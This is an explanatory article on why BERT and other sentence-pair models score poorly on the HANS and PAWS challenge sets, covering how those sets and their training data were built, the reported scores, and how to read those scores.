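# How transformer models generalise to the HANS and PAWS test sets, and the shortcut-learning explanation

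## The two tasks, their training data and the models trained on them

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) and PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) are English-language test sets for programs that compare two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, and Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) introduced PAWS in a paper of the same name. The programs are typically neural networks trained first on a large body of general text and then on several hundred thousand labelled sentence pairs. They correctly label roughly 85 to 90% of new pairs of the kind they trained on, but early networks did far worse on HANS and PAWS. In both test sets, one sentence in each pair reuses the other's words, and the usual explanation for the low scores is that the networks had learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. How plausible this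 explanation is depends on the training pairs.

### Natural language inference and MNLI

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from the annotation guidelines of SNLI, an earlier NLI dataset built on photo captions. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may or may not be chasing a stick.

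Most models in the HANS literature were trained on MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from existing texts and hired 387 crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and the workers knew which label each hypothesis had to fit before they wrote it.

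The training set has 392,702 pairs from five genres: fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. The development and test sets have 20,000 pairs each, half from the same five genres ("matched") and half from five others ("mismatched"), such as fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission report. Four workers besides the writer labelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. Training pairs were not checked this way and keep their writer's label. Among the checked pairs, the vote overruled the writer on 5.6% and produced no majority on another 1.8%, so the training labels presumably contain errors at about that rate.

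Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses to fit assigned labels, which left clues to the labels in the wording. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 53% of MNLI correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 55.5% on MNLI with a different model and did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. Some of these clues are single words, such as "never" and "nothing", which appear mostly in contradictions.

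### Paraphrase identification and QQP

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC", which are paraphrases. "Flights from Florida to New York" uses exactly the same words as the first phrase but has a different meaning.

The standard training set here is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which the question-and-answer site Quora released with a yes-or-no label for whether the two questions in each pair are duplicates. The full release has 404,290 labelled pairs, of which 63% are not duplicates, according to *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019). Researchers mostly use the split in *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018). That split has about 364,000 training pairs.

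In QQP, unlike MNLI, nobody wrote one member of a pair to match the other, but the selection of pairs is still skewed. According to Quora's announcement, reprinted in Kaggle's *First Quora Dataset Release*, the first round of sampling returned too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions". Related questions share a topic and some vocabulary, but they seldom consist of the same words in a different order, so a pair like the two flight directions hardly ever appears among the negative examples.

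### BERT, pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT is the reference point for nearly all the work on HANS and PAWS. It is a transformer, a network built from layers of an operation called self-attention. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google, who released it in 2018 (*BERT*), trained it in two stages.

Pre-training used 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random and replaced most of them with a blank, and the network had to predict the originals from the context on both sides. In a second exercise, the network received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source.

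Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one task with labelled examples. For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis go in as a single sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between the two sentences. Each word piece enters as a vector that combines its identity, its position in the sequence and which of the two sentences it belongs to. Every layer then recomputes the vector at each position as a weighted mix of information from all positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. Any word of the hypothesis can thus draw on any word of the premise, and the other way round. After the last layer (the twelfth in BERT-base, the smaller version) a small classifier takes the final vector at the classification marker, $C$, and turns it into label probabilities:

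$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

In BERT-base, $C$ has 768 numbers, and $W$ has one row of 768 weights per label. MNLI's three labels therefore add 2,304 new weights to the about 110 million learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning adjusts all of these weights to minimise $-\log p$ of the correct label, typically in three passes over the data.

BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy on the matched MNLI test set and 83.4% on the mismatched one. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 86.7% and 85.9%. Zhang and colleagues report over 90% for BERT on QQP. Much of this accuracy comes from pre-training. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the BERT-base architecture from random weights and got 67.9% on MNLI, against 84.5% with pre-training.

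BERT's input includes the position of each token, so it can in principle tell "the doctor saw the lawyer" from "the lawyer saw the doctor". Attention also makes it easy to check whether each word of one sentence has a match in the other. A model could therefore use the overlap heuristic, which is to answer "entailment" or "paraphrase" when the two sentences share their words. The loss depends only on the output label, so it does not favour using word order over the heuristic on pairs where both give the same answer. Only the counterexamples, the training pairs that contradict the heuristic, directly train the network to do anything else when overlap is high.

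### How often the overlap heuristic is right in training

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs that support or contradict three versions of the heuristic. The broadest, lexical overlap, predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The subsequence version also requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent version requires it to be a complete phrase in the premise's grammatical tree. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

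| Version of the heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Only about a third of MNLI pairs are entailments, so a rule that predicts entailment correctly in 89% of the cases it covers is very informative. The narrower versions of the rule are right even more often. Without the subsequence cases, the top row has 884 pairs that support the rule and 189 that contradict it, so the rule is right 82% of the time when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but not in one unbroken run.

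Even the 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the heuristic than they look. In 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A network can handle those by learning a second simple rule, that a missing negation means contradiction, and still keep the heuristic. The remaining 128 include pairs whose label depends on sentence structure, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" followed by "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Label noise weakens the evidence further. If the 5.6% rate at which checkers overruled writers held evenly across the training set, which is a crude assumption, about 135 of the 2,419 fully overlapping pairs would be mislabelled, roughly as many as the exceptions that negation does not explain.

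Tu and colleagues give a much higher figure: 727 pairs in MNLI that are not entailments although every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Their wording matches McCoy and colleagues' definition of lexical overlap, and they don't explain the difference where they report the number. Tu and colleagues class 85% of the 727, or about 618, as the lexical overlap type, which leaves about 109 for the two narrower types. The corresponding figures from McCoy and colleagues are 189 and 72. Most of the surplus is therefore among hypotheses that rearrange or skip words, where the count depends most on how a script treats capital letters, punctuation and repeated words. Looser word matching would explain the gap, but this is a guess. Looser matching would also find more supporting pairs, so the 727 cannot be set against the 2,158 supporting pairs to conclude that the heuristic is right only 75% of the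 time.

The imbalance probably comes from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. A quick way to write a sentence that must be true is to delete words from the premise. Writing a false or doubtful one using only the premise's words takes more thought than adding a new detail or a "not". Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and suggest that crowdworkers often deleted words to write them. They report similar trends in MNLI, but the pattern is weaker there, at roughly 1.6% and 0.1% by McCoy and colleagues' counts.

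Fully overlapping pairs make up only 0.6% of the MNLI training set, but the bias towards "entailment" at high overlap seems specific to them, which makes the counts in the table the relevant ones. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) sorted NLI pairs by the share of overlapping words. BERT and RoBERTa (a later model with the same architecture and more pre-training text) were strongly biased towards "entailment" at full overlap, but showed no notable bias between 80% and just under 100%. This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that each additional shared word makes the network more likely to predict "entailment". On pairs with less than 20% overlap, the bias was towards "non-entailment", and BERT was right on 55.5% of entailments and 96.7% of non-entailments.

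QQP has the same imbalance, but in fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 pairs in which both questions consist of exactly the same words, and only about 20% of those are not paraphrases. A typical pair is "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", where the order doesn't change the meaning. The heuristic is therefore right on about 80% of these pairs, although only 37% of all pairs in QQP are paraphrases. Tu and colleagues count 247 counterexamples, close to the 200 or so implied by Zhang and colleagues' figures.

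### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

The ordinary way to test a trained model is to hold back some of the labelled data and measure accuracy on it. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, state the assumption behind this as an equation. With $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the labels, an in-distribution test has

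$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$$

and in an out-of-distribution test the two differ. Equality means that whatever regularities the training data contain, accidental ones included, hold in the test data to the same degree.

Counterexamples make up 0.07% of the MNLI training set by McCoy and colleagues' count and 0.19% by Tu and colleagues'. At those rates, a matched development set of 10,000 pairs should contain between 7 and 19 of them. A model that understood every sentence perfectly but answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis words all occur in the premise would still score 99.8% or better. A total failure on the counterexamples would be hard to detect in the overall score, because BERT-base makes about 1,500 errors on a set of that size, and in Tu and colleagues' experiments its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs that differed only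 in their random choices. Scoring the counterexamples separately would not help much, because a dozen examples are too few for a reliable estimate. The same is true of QQP, where 10,000 pairs would contain about 25 with identical words, of which about five would be non-paraphrases.

The mismatched half of MNLI is technically out-of-distribution, since its genres do not occur in training. It still does not expose the heuristic, probably because workers wrote its hypotheses under similar instructions and so with the same habits. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that counterexamples to the heuristic are scarce in crowdsourced NLI data, whatever the genre.

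Development accuracy can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for much longer than usual and separately tracked accuracy on a rare group, non-entailments in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Overall development accuracy stopped rising around the fifth pass over the data, but accuracy on the rare group kept improving until about the tenth. The normal practice of stopping when overall accuracy levels off therefore ends training too early for these pairs.

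A test can detect the overlap heuristic only if it contains many pairs on which the heuristic fails. Half of the fully overlapping pairs in HANS are non-entailments, compared with 11% in MNLI by McCoy and colleagues' counts. A test set built for this purpose usually differs from the training data in other ways too, such as vocabulary, sentence length and grammatical constructions. A low score could therefore result from the overlap heuristic or have other causes.

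## How HANS and PAWS were built and what the first models scored

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates, which let them choose every word and grammatical construction and so rule out some other possible causes of a low score. Zhang and colleagues built PAWS from real sentences. A program rearranged the words, and people corrected and labelled the results. Both sets combine pairs on which the overlap heuristic is wrong with similar pairs on which it is right, so they test whether a model can tell the two kinds apart.

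### The three heuristics and how they nest

HANS targets the three versions of the overlap heuristic that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI. For each version, the table gives one sentence pair where the heuristic leads to the wrong label.

| Heuristic | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
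| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete unit in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. "The artist slept" is a constituent because it is a whole clause inside its premise. "The actor danced" is not a constituent, even though its words are adjacent in the premise, because "the actor" belongs to the phrase "near the actor" and it was the doctor who danced.

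The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is itself a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, so a model that follows lexical overlap also makes all the mistakes of the other two. To tell the heuristics apart, McCoy and colleagues excluded hypotheses that are subsequences of their premise from the lexical overlap part of HANS, and hypotheses that are constituents of their premise from the subsequence part. A model that used only the constituent heuristic would therefore fail on the constituent part alone, while a model that used lexical overlap would fail on all three.

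### Templates and controls in HANS

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it does not. A template is a sentence pair with slots for nouns (N), verbs (V) and prepositions (P). One of the subsequence templates is

$$\text{The } N_1\ P \text{ the } N_2\ V \;\nrightarrow\; \text{The } N_2\ V$$

and one way to fill it is "The lawyer by the actor ran", followed by "The actor ran". A program filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times. HANS therefore has 30,000 pairs, 10,000 for each heuristic, and exactly half are entailments.

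Many of the constructions occur with both labels. A passive premise such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails that the tourists supported the authors. Another template pairs a passive premise with a hypothesis that reverses the roles, which the premise does not entail. A model that linked passives to one label would get half of these pairs wrong. In the constituent part, the label often depends on a single word. "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails that they resigned, but the same sentence with "probably" does not. Replacing "because" with "unless", "remembered that" with "said that", or "and" with "or" also changes the label from entailment to non-entailment.

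HANS has two controls against unfair ways to pass or fail, the first of which concerns plausibility. If HANS paired the premise "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books don't read, without comparing the sentences. McCoy and colleagues therefore took most of their vocabulary from an earlier collection in which every noun is a plausible subject of every verb or a plausible object of every transitive verb, and checked their additions by hand. There is some evidence that this worked. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that a model that sees only the hypothesis scored 48.2%, 48.7% and 50.4% on the three parts of HANS, where guessing would give 50%. The wording clues that help such models on MNLI therefore don't help on HANS.

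The other control concerns verbs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but to recognise this, a model must have learned that a clause can follow "believed". The test would be unfair if the verb had appeared in training only with a noun phrase after it, as in "I believed the man". McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the template relies on.

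### The 2019 scores on HANS

HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", while MNLI has three. McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" because the difference between them was often unclear in HANS's sentence pairs. For example, one pair has the premise "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Both could be true, which suggests "neutral", but a reader would normally take the premise to imply that the help went one way, which suggests "contradiction".

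An MNLI model still produces three probabilities, which must be converted to HANS's two labels. McCoy and colleagues took the most probable of the three labels and then counted "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Under this rule, a model that gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction is scored as answering "entailment", although it gives the other two labels 60% together. Adding those two probabilities before comparing would change the answer to "non-entailment". In practice the choice made little difference, because the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to one label. Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" before training also gave similar results.

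They tested four models, all trained on MNLI and on no HANS examples. Three of them represent a sentence in ways that might each favour a different heuristic:

- DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about their order.
- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) reads each sentence in order with a recurrent network.
- SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines words into phrases according to a parse tree that it receives with the sentence.

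The fourth model was BERT-base. In the table, "consistent" examples are those the overlap heuristic gets right, here the entailments, and "inconsistent" examples are those it gets wrong. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI | Consistent: lexical | Consistent: subseq. | Consistent: const. | Inconsistent: lexical | Inconsistent: subseq. | Inconsistent: const. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
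| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models labelled nearly every pair "entailment". This is unsurprising for DA on pairs that differ only in word order, because its input is the same for "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". ESIM receives word order but did no better. SPINN had the lowest MNLI score but beat the other three on the subsequence part, perhaps because a string like "the actor danced" never forms a unit in its input. BERT did best on lexical overlap but still scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

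BERT's few successes were concentrated in some constructions. The next table pairs each construction's entailed examples with its non-entailed ones where HANS has both.

| Construction | Correct when entailed (%) | Correct when not entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | – | 0 |
| Passive | 100 | 0 |
| Noun with a prepositional phrase | 100 | 25 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 77 | 39 |
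| Clause introduced by "because", "unless" etc. | 100 | 50 |
| Main clause beside such a clause | 100 | 0 |
| Clause after a verb such as "remembered" or "said" | 99 | 22 |
| Clauses joined by "and" (entailed) or "or" (not) | 100 | 1 |
| Sentence with "certainly", "probably" etc. | 100 | 8 |

A model that only checked for overlap would score 0% throughout the right-hand column, so BERT was using something else as well, at least some of the time. The 39% for conjunctions ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor") overstates how well BERT distinguished entailments from non-entailments, because it answered "entailment" to 77% of the true cases and 61% of the false ones, a difference of only 16 points. With prepositional phrases the difference was 25 points, although the score in the right-hand column is lower.

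Given conditional sentences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but never did so for "The lawyer danced". It may have learned that "if" casts doubt on the words directly after it, but not how it affects the rest of the sentence.

### Human scores on HANS

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS, since the models' low scores would mean less if people failed too. They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each of them 57 HANS pairs and 10 very easy control pairs, such as a sentence followed by its own negation. They excluded the 105 people who got a control pair wrong, and the remaining 95 averaged 76%. Three linguists who were unfamiliar with HANS averaged 97%.

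HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. The workers scored 76% on HANS, while workers from the same marketplace had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study by Nangia and Bowman. The lower score is probably due in part to quick reading, since the retained workers took about nine seconds on a pair. Unlike the models, they did about equally well on both classes, getting 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, while BERT got 97% and 12%. If the workers had relied on overlap as the models seemed to, they would have done much better on the entailments than on the non-entailments.

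### How PAWS was built

Zhang and colleagues wanted natural-sounding sentence pairs with the same or nearly the same words in a different order. Random shuffling would produce mostly nonsense, which a model could reject for the wrong reason. They used word swapping and back translation.

Word swapping works as follows:

1. A tagger marks the part of speech of every word, and a second program marks names of people, places and organisations. "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes a noun, a preposition, a place, a preposition and a place.
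2. The program treats this sequence of tags as a template and refills it from left to right, using only the words of the original sentence. The first place slot can take either "New York" or "Florida", and whichever name goes there is no longer available for the other slot. The new sentence therefore has exactly the same words as the old one.
3. A language model (a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is) scores the partial sentences, and the search keeps the best 100 at each step.
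4. The best complete sentence other than the original goes forward if it is nearly as probable as the original.

With $s$ for the original sentence, $s'$ for the new one and $LM$ for the logarithm of the probability, the condition in step 4 is

$$LM(s') \geq LM(s) - 3.0$$

If the logarithm is natural, the new sentence can be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences yielded an acceptable swap. The program also removed 99% of the swaps that just reordered a list, such as "A and B" to "B and A", because they were so common.

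Human annotators saw each surviving new sentence without its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". Five annotators then judged whether each new sentence was a paraphrase of its source.

| | Quora | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped sentences sent to annotators | 16,280 | 50,000 |
| Accepted unchanged | 10,699 | 39,903 |
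| Corrected | 3,626 | 7,387 |
| Rejected | 1,955 | 2,710 |
| Pairs judged paraphrases | 4,693 | 5,725 |
| Pairs judged not paraphrases | 9,632 | 41,565 |
| Pairs with at least four of five votes | 12,665 | 43,647 |

Zhang and colleagues used only the pairs in the last row for their experiments. In one pair that failed the four-vote requirement, the first question is why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swaps the centuries. Three of the five annotators thought the meaning had changed. Among the pairs that passed, individual votes matched the majority 95.8% of the time for Quora and 97.5% for Wikipedia.

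Swapping words usually changes the meaning, and 67% of the Quora swaps and 88% of the Wikipedia swaps were not paraphrases. To obtain more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues used back translation. A translation system produced five German versions of a sentence, and another translated each back into English in five ways, for up to 25 candidates. The two sentences no longer had to contain exactly the same words, but their counts of each word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia".

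They also measured how much the word order had changed. Their program matches words between the two sentences, then calculates the inversion rate, which is the share of pairs of matched words that appear in reverse order. In one example with six matched words, 9 of the 15 pairs are reversed, so the rate is 0.6. At least half of the selected sentences had to exceed 0.02. This is a weak requirement, since two sentences with 20 matched words meet it with only four reversed pairs out of 190. Some back translations therefore differ from their source mainly in a replaced word, such as "founded" for "formed". Annotators judged 94.9% of the 26,897 back-translated pairs to be paraphrases.

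The last step balances the labels by combining the two methods. Suppose $s_1$ is an original sentence, $s_2$ its swapped version and $s_1'$ its back translation. If people judged both $s_2$ and $s_1'$ to be paraphrases of $s_1$, the two count as paraphrases of each other. If exactly one is, the new pair counts as a non-paraphrase. If neither is, the label can't be inferred and the pair is left out. This step also adds non-paraphrases in which a word has been replaced, which makes a replaced word a less reliable sign of a paraphrase.

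The Wikipedia set, PAWS-Wiki, has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The Quora set, PAWS-QQP, has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. It contains only swapped pairs, such as "What should I prefer study or job?" and the same question with "study" and "job" exchanged, because the translation systems did poorly on Quora questions. PAWS-QQP is the natural test for a model trained on QQP, since both contain Quora questions, but 11,988 of its pairs are for training. Google's *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* lists the other 677 as development pairs and has no PAWS-QQP test set, so published PAWS-QQP scores normally refer to those 677.

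### The 2019 scores on PAWS-QQP

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on PAWS-QQP. Three of them, ESIM, BERT and Decomposable Attention (DecAtt), also appear in the HANS experiments. BOW (bag of words) represents a sentence by its single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and classifies two sentences as paraphrases if their representations are similar enough. BiLSTM does the same with a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions. DIIN (Densely Interactive Inference Network) compares short word sequences across the two sentences.

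| Model | QQP accuracy (%) | PAWS-QQP accuracy (%) | PAWS-QQP ranking score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 83.2 | 29.0 | 27.1 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 26.9 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 35.1 |

Accuracy on QQP predicted very little about accuracy on PAWS-QQP. BERT was more than seven points ahead of BOW on QQP but only 4.5 points ahead on PAWS-QQP. ESIM had the highest PAWS-QQP accuracy, although it was the second weakest model on QQP.

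The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases, regardless of the cut-off between "yes" and "no". This matters because a model could rank the pairs well and still answer "paraphrase" to all of them if all their scores were above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off would then fix the problem. But the six models got between 26% and 38%, and a random ranking would get about 28%, the share of paraphrases in the 677 pairs, so the models could barely tell the two kinds of pair apart at any cut-off.

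### How to read a score

Overall accuracy mixes two quantities that should be kept apart. Let $A_c$ be a model's accuracy on the consistent examples and $A_i$ its accuracy on the inconsistent ones. In PAWS-QQP, the paraphrases are the consistent examples and the non-paraphrases the inconsistent ones. Overall accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{HANS}} = 0.5\,A_c + 0.5\,A_i \qquad A_{\text{PAWS-QQP}} = 0.282\,A_c + 0.718\,A_i$$

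The weights for PAWS-QQP come from Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, where paraphrases make up 28.2% of the 677 pairs, slightly less than in PAWS-QQP as a whole. That is about 191 paraphrases and 486 non-paraphrases. A program that ignores its input gets the following scores:

| Strategy | HANS (%) | PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|---|
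| Always "entailment" or "paraphrase" | 50 | 28 |
| Always "non-entailment" or "not a paraphrase" | 50 | 72 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 |

The overall HANS score does not distinguish the three strategies. BERT's results in the 2019 table average about 55% because it was almost always right on one half of the test set and almost always wrong on the other. That average could easily be misread as slightly better than guessing.

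PAWS-QQP has the opposite problem, because the overall score depends heavily on which answer a model gives more often. A program that always answers "not a paraphrase" gets 72%, while ELECTRA-large, a later model that Bandel and colleagues trained on QQP, gets only about 57%. ELECTRA-large is right on 94% of the paraphrases but only 42% of the non-paraphrases.

Zhang and colleagues report overall accuracy for the six models, but accuracy on paraphrases and non-paraphrases can be estimated from the share of each in the test set. If BERT labelled every paraphrase correctly, its overall accuracy of 33.5% implies that it labelled 7% of the non-paraphrases correctly. If it labelled 90% of the paraphrases correctly, the figure for non-paraphrases is 11%. Both estimates are close to BERT's 12% accuracy on the inconsistent half of HANS.

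Bandel and colleagues summarise the imbalance in one number, the HEUR score (for "heuristic"):

$$\text{HEUR} = A_c - A_i$$

A model that always follows the overlap heuristic has a HEUR score of 100, and one that always does the opposite has −100. The 2019 HANS results give scores of 97 for DA, 98 for ESIM, 89 for SPINN, 85 for BERT and −2 for the Mechanical Turk workers. Bandel and colleagues use only the lexical overlap part of HANS, on which the 2019 BERT would score 79, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

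A HEUR score near zero doesn't show that a model is good, because a perfect model and random guessing both score zero. A falling score is an improvement only if $A_i$ rises by more than $A_c$ falls, so it is safest to report both accuracies, from which readers can calculate the score. The score also describes a pattern of answers without identifying its cause. A model that answered "entailment" whenever it met an unfamiliar kind of sentence would score 100 on HANS without checking for overlap.

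### Objections to the test sets

People rarely write sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", so critics can reasonably doubt that failures on them matter for ordinary text. HANS is also somewhat less varied than its size suggests. Its 30,000 pairs come from only 30 templates, and pairs from the same template differ mainly in their nouns and verbs. If a model fails on 1,000 subject-object swaps, that is strong evidence about how it handles those swaps but weak evidence about how it handles constructions that HANS lacks. Each template also has the same weight in the score, however rare the construction is in real text.

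The templates make the comparison within HANS cleaner, because the entailed pairs have the same vocabulary and stilted style as the non-entailed ones. The models got nearly all the entailed pairs right, so odd sentences did not by themselves lead to errors. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an earlier dataset by Dasgupta and colleagues, with sentences saying that one animal is or is not nastier than another. These sentences use different vocabulary and a construction that HANS does not contain. BERT was right on all the entailments, but on only 28% of the short non-entailments and 26% of the long ones. This imbalance is similar to the one on HANS but milder, though these sentences are artificial too.

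HANS also differs from MNLI in sentence length and amount of overlap. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* hypothesises that this mismatch explains its own model's low HANS scores. Training sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens, of which only one or two overlap, while HANS sentences are shorter and all but one or two tokens overlap. The model was trained on input with many tokens masked, but its HANS input had almost no masks, so the paper suggests that the mismatch would hurt this kind of model in particular. The mismatch is less of a concern for BERT and the other standard models, but high accuracy on the entailed half of HANS does not rule it out, since a model might default to "entailment" on unfamiliar input. Ruling that out takes experiments that change the training data.

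Three of the subsequence templates in HANS produce garden-path sentences, which people also tend to misread at first. In "The managers heard the secretary resigned", most readers initially take the secretary to be what the managers heard. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tested a model with 530 billion parameters on HANS, with 32 solved examples in its prompt. The model did worst on sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", getting 26% right. It also failed on more than half of the pairs like "The secretary and the lawyers called the president", followed by "The secretary called the president", which hardly anyone would find confusing.

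Garden paths explain very little of the 2019 results. Without those three templates, BERT's average on the non-entailed pairs rises only from 12% to 14%, and it also fails completely on plain passives and subject-object swaps. Garden paths could still account for some of the workers' errors, since people may have been misled by overlap in a few templates even though their averages were balanced, at 75% and 77%. Garden paths are therefore a good reason to look at HANS results by construction.

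Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), who combined ten datasets into the benchmark *PARAPHRASUS*, suspect that the word swapping used to make PAWS leaves artificial patterns in the data. A model that they trained on PAWS-Wiki had an error rate of 15% on a multilingual version of PAWS but 54% on a set of very similar sentences from another source. They also found doubtful labels. In one pair, one sentence has 568 guns of a certain model in the Polish inventory, and the other has 568 Polish guns in the inventory of that model. PAWS labels the pair a non-paraphrase, which is correct only on a very strict reading.

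To see whether bad labels were the problem, Michail and colleagues had Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, relabel the PAWS-Wiki training set, and then trained again on the new labels. The average error across the benchmark rose from 27.5% to between 34% and 46%, depending on the prompt, and they concluded that the original labels are "of mostly good quality". The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because Llama 3 got about 40% of the multilingual PAWS pairs wrong, and labels that inaccurate would make any training set worse. The votes of the five annotators are better evidence, because they agreed closely and the experiments excluded the pairs on which they were split. However, their agreement supports only the labels of pairs that people judged, which leaves out the combined pairs in PAWS-Wiki, since those were labelled by rule. PAWS-QQP has no combined pairs.

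PAWS-QQP is too small for fine comparisons between models. With 677 pairs and an accuracy near 34%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the 2019 results for BERT, BiLSTM, DecAtt and DIIN are statistically indistinguishable. Scores also vary between training runs. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, repeated the BERT experiment and got 34.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The deviation reached 5.2 points for models that they trained further to improve robustness. Tu and colleagues got 36.1% for BERT after longer training. These variations are small compared with the main finding, a drop of more than 50 points from QQP, which three groups have now reproduced. But a difference of two or three points between two models on PAWS-QQP means little without repeated runs.

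The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face does not offer PAWS-QQP because of the licence on the Quora questions, so researchers have to download the original questions and rebuild the set with a script.

Scores on HANS and PAWS are also hard to compare because the sentences differ so much in length and complexity. Tu and colleagues found that the longer sentence in each pair averaged 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS. Parse trees averaged 11.4 levels in PAWS and 7.5 in HANS. BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP fell as sentences became longer and their trees deeper. A model that relies equally on word overlap in both test sets might therefore do worse on PAWS because it handles long sentences poorly. But difficulty alone would push accuracy on PAWS-QQP towards 50%, the score expected from guessing. All six models scored well below that, and BERT did little better than BOW, which uses almost no information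 about word order.

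## The shortcut-learning explanation and its rivals

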